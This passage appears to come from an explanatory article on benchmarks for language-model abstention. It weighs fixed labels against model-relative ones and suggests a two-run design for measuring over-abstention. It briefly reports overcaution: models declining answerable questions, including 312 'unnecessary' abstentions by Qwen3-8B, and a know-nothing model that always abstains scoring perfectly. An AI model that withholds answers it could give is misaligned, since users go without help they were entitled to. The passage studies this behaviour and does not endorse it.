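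Fixed labels also take much less work, because annotators can label a question once and everyone can reuse the result. Cheng and colleagues needed ten replies to each of nearly 99,000 questions, and would have to collect them again for every new model.

The most important advantage of labels that don't depend on the model is that every model takes the same test. UA-Bench instead scores model uncertainty on the olympiad problems that each model failed, which were about 10% of them for Gemini 3 Flash and 62% for GPT-4o. Gemini's set is presumably harder, so GPT-4o's higher score (80.6% against 70.7%) doesn't show that it would recognize its limits better on the same problems.

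A fixed label also prevents a model from scoring well by knowing nothing. A model that knew nothing and always admitted it would have a truthful rate of 100% on its own Idk labels, but it would be useless. When a model declines a question that has an answer, the user goes without that answer, even if the model was right to decline.

The better choice depends on what the test is for:

| Purpose | Label |
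|---|---|
| Comparing how useful different models are | Fixed |
| Checking whether a model notices a false premise or a missing fact | Fixed |
| Checking whether a model abstains when it would otherwise be wrong | Model-relative |
| Training a model to admit what it doesn't know | Model-relative |
| Deciding whether to ask the user or search the web | Fixed for faults in the question, model-relative for gaps in knowledge |

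Researchers can get much of the benefit of both fixed and model-dependent labels by running a fixed benchmark twice. The model may abstain in the first run but must answer every answerable question in the second. The fixed labels still give recall and over-abstention, and the forced answers show which over-abstentions withheld a correct answer and which avoided a wrong one. Wagner did part of this when he sorted SelfAware's answerable questions by whether a model got them right. For Qwen3-8B on Know2Guess, a second run of 867 questions would show how many of its 312 "unnecessary" abstentions avoided a wrong answer.
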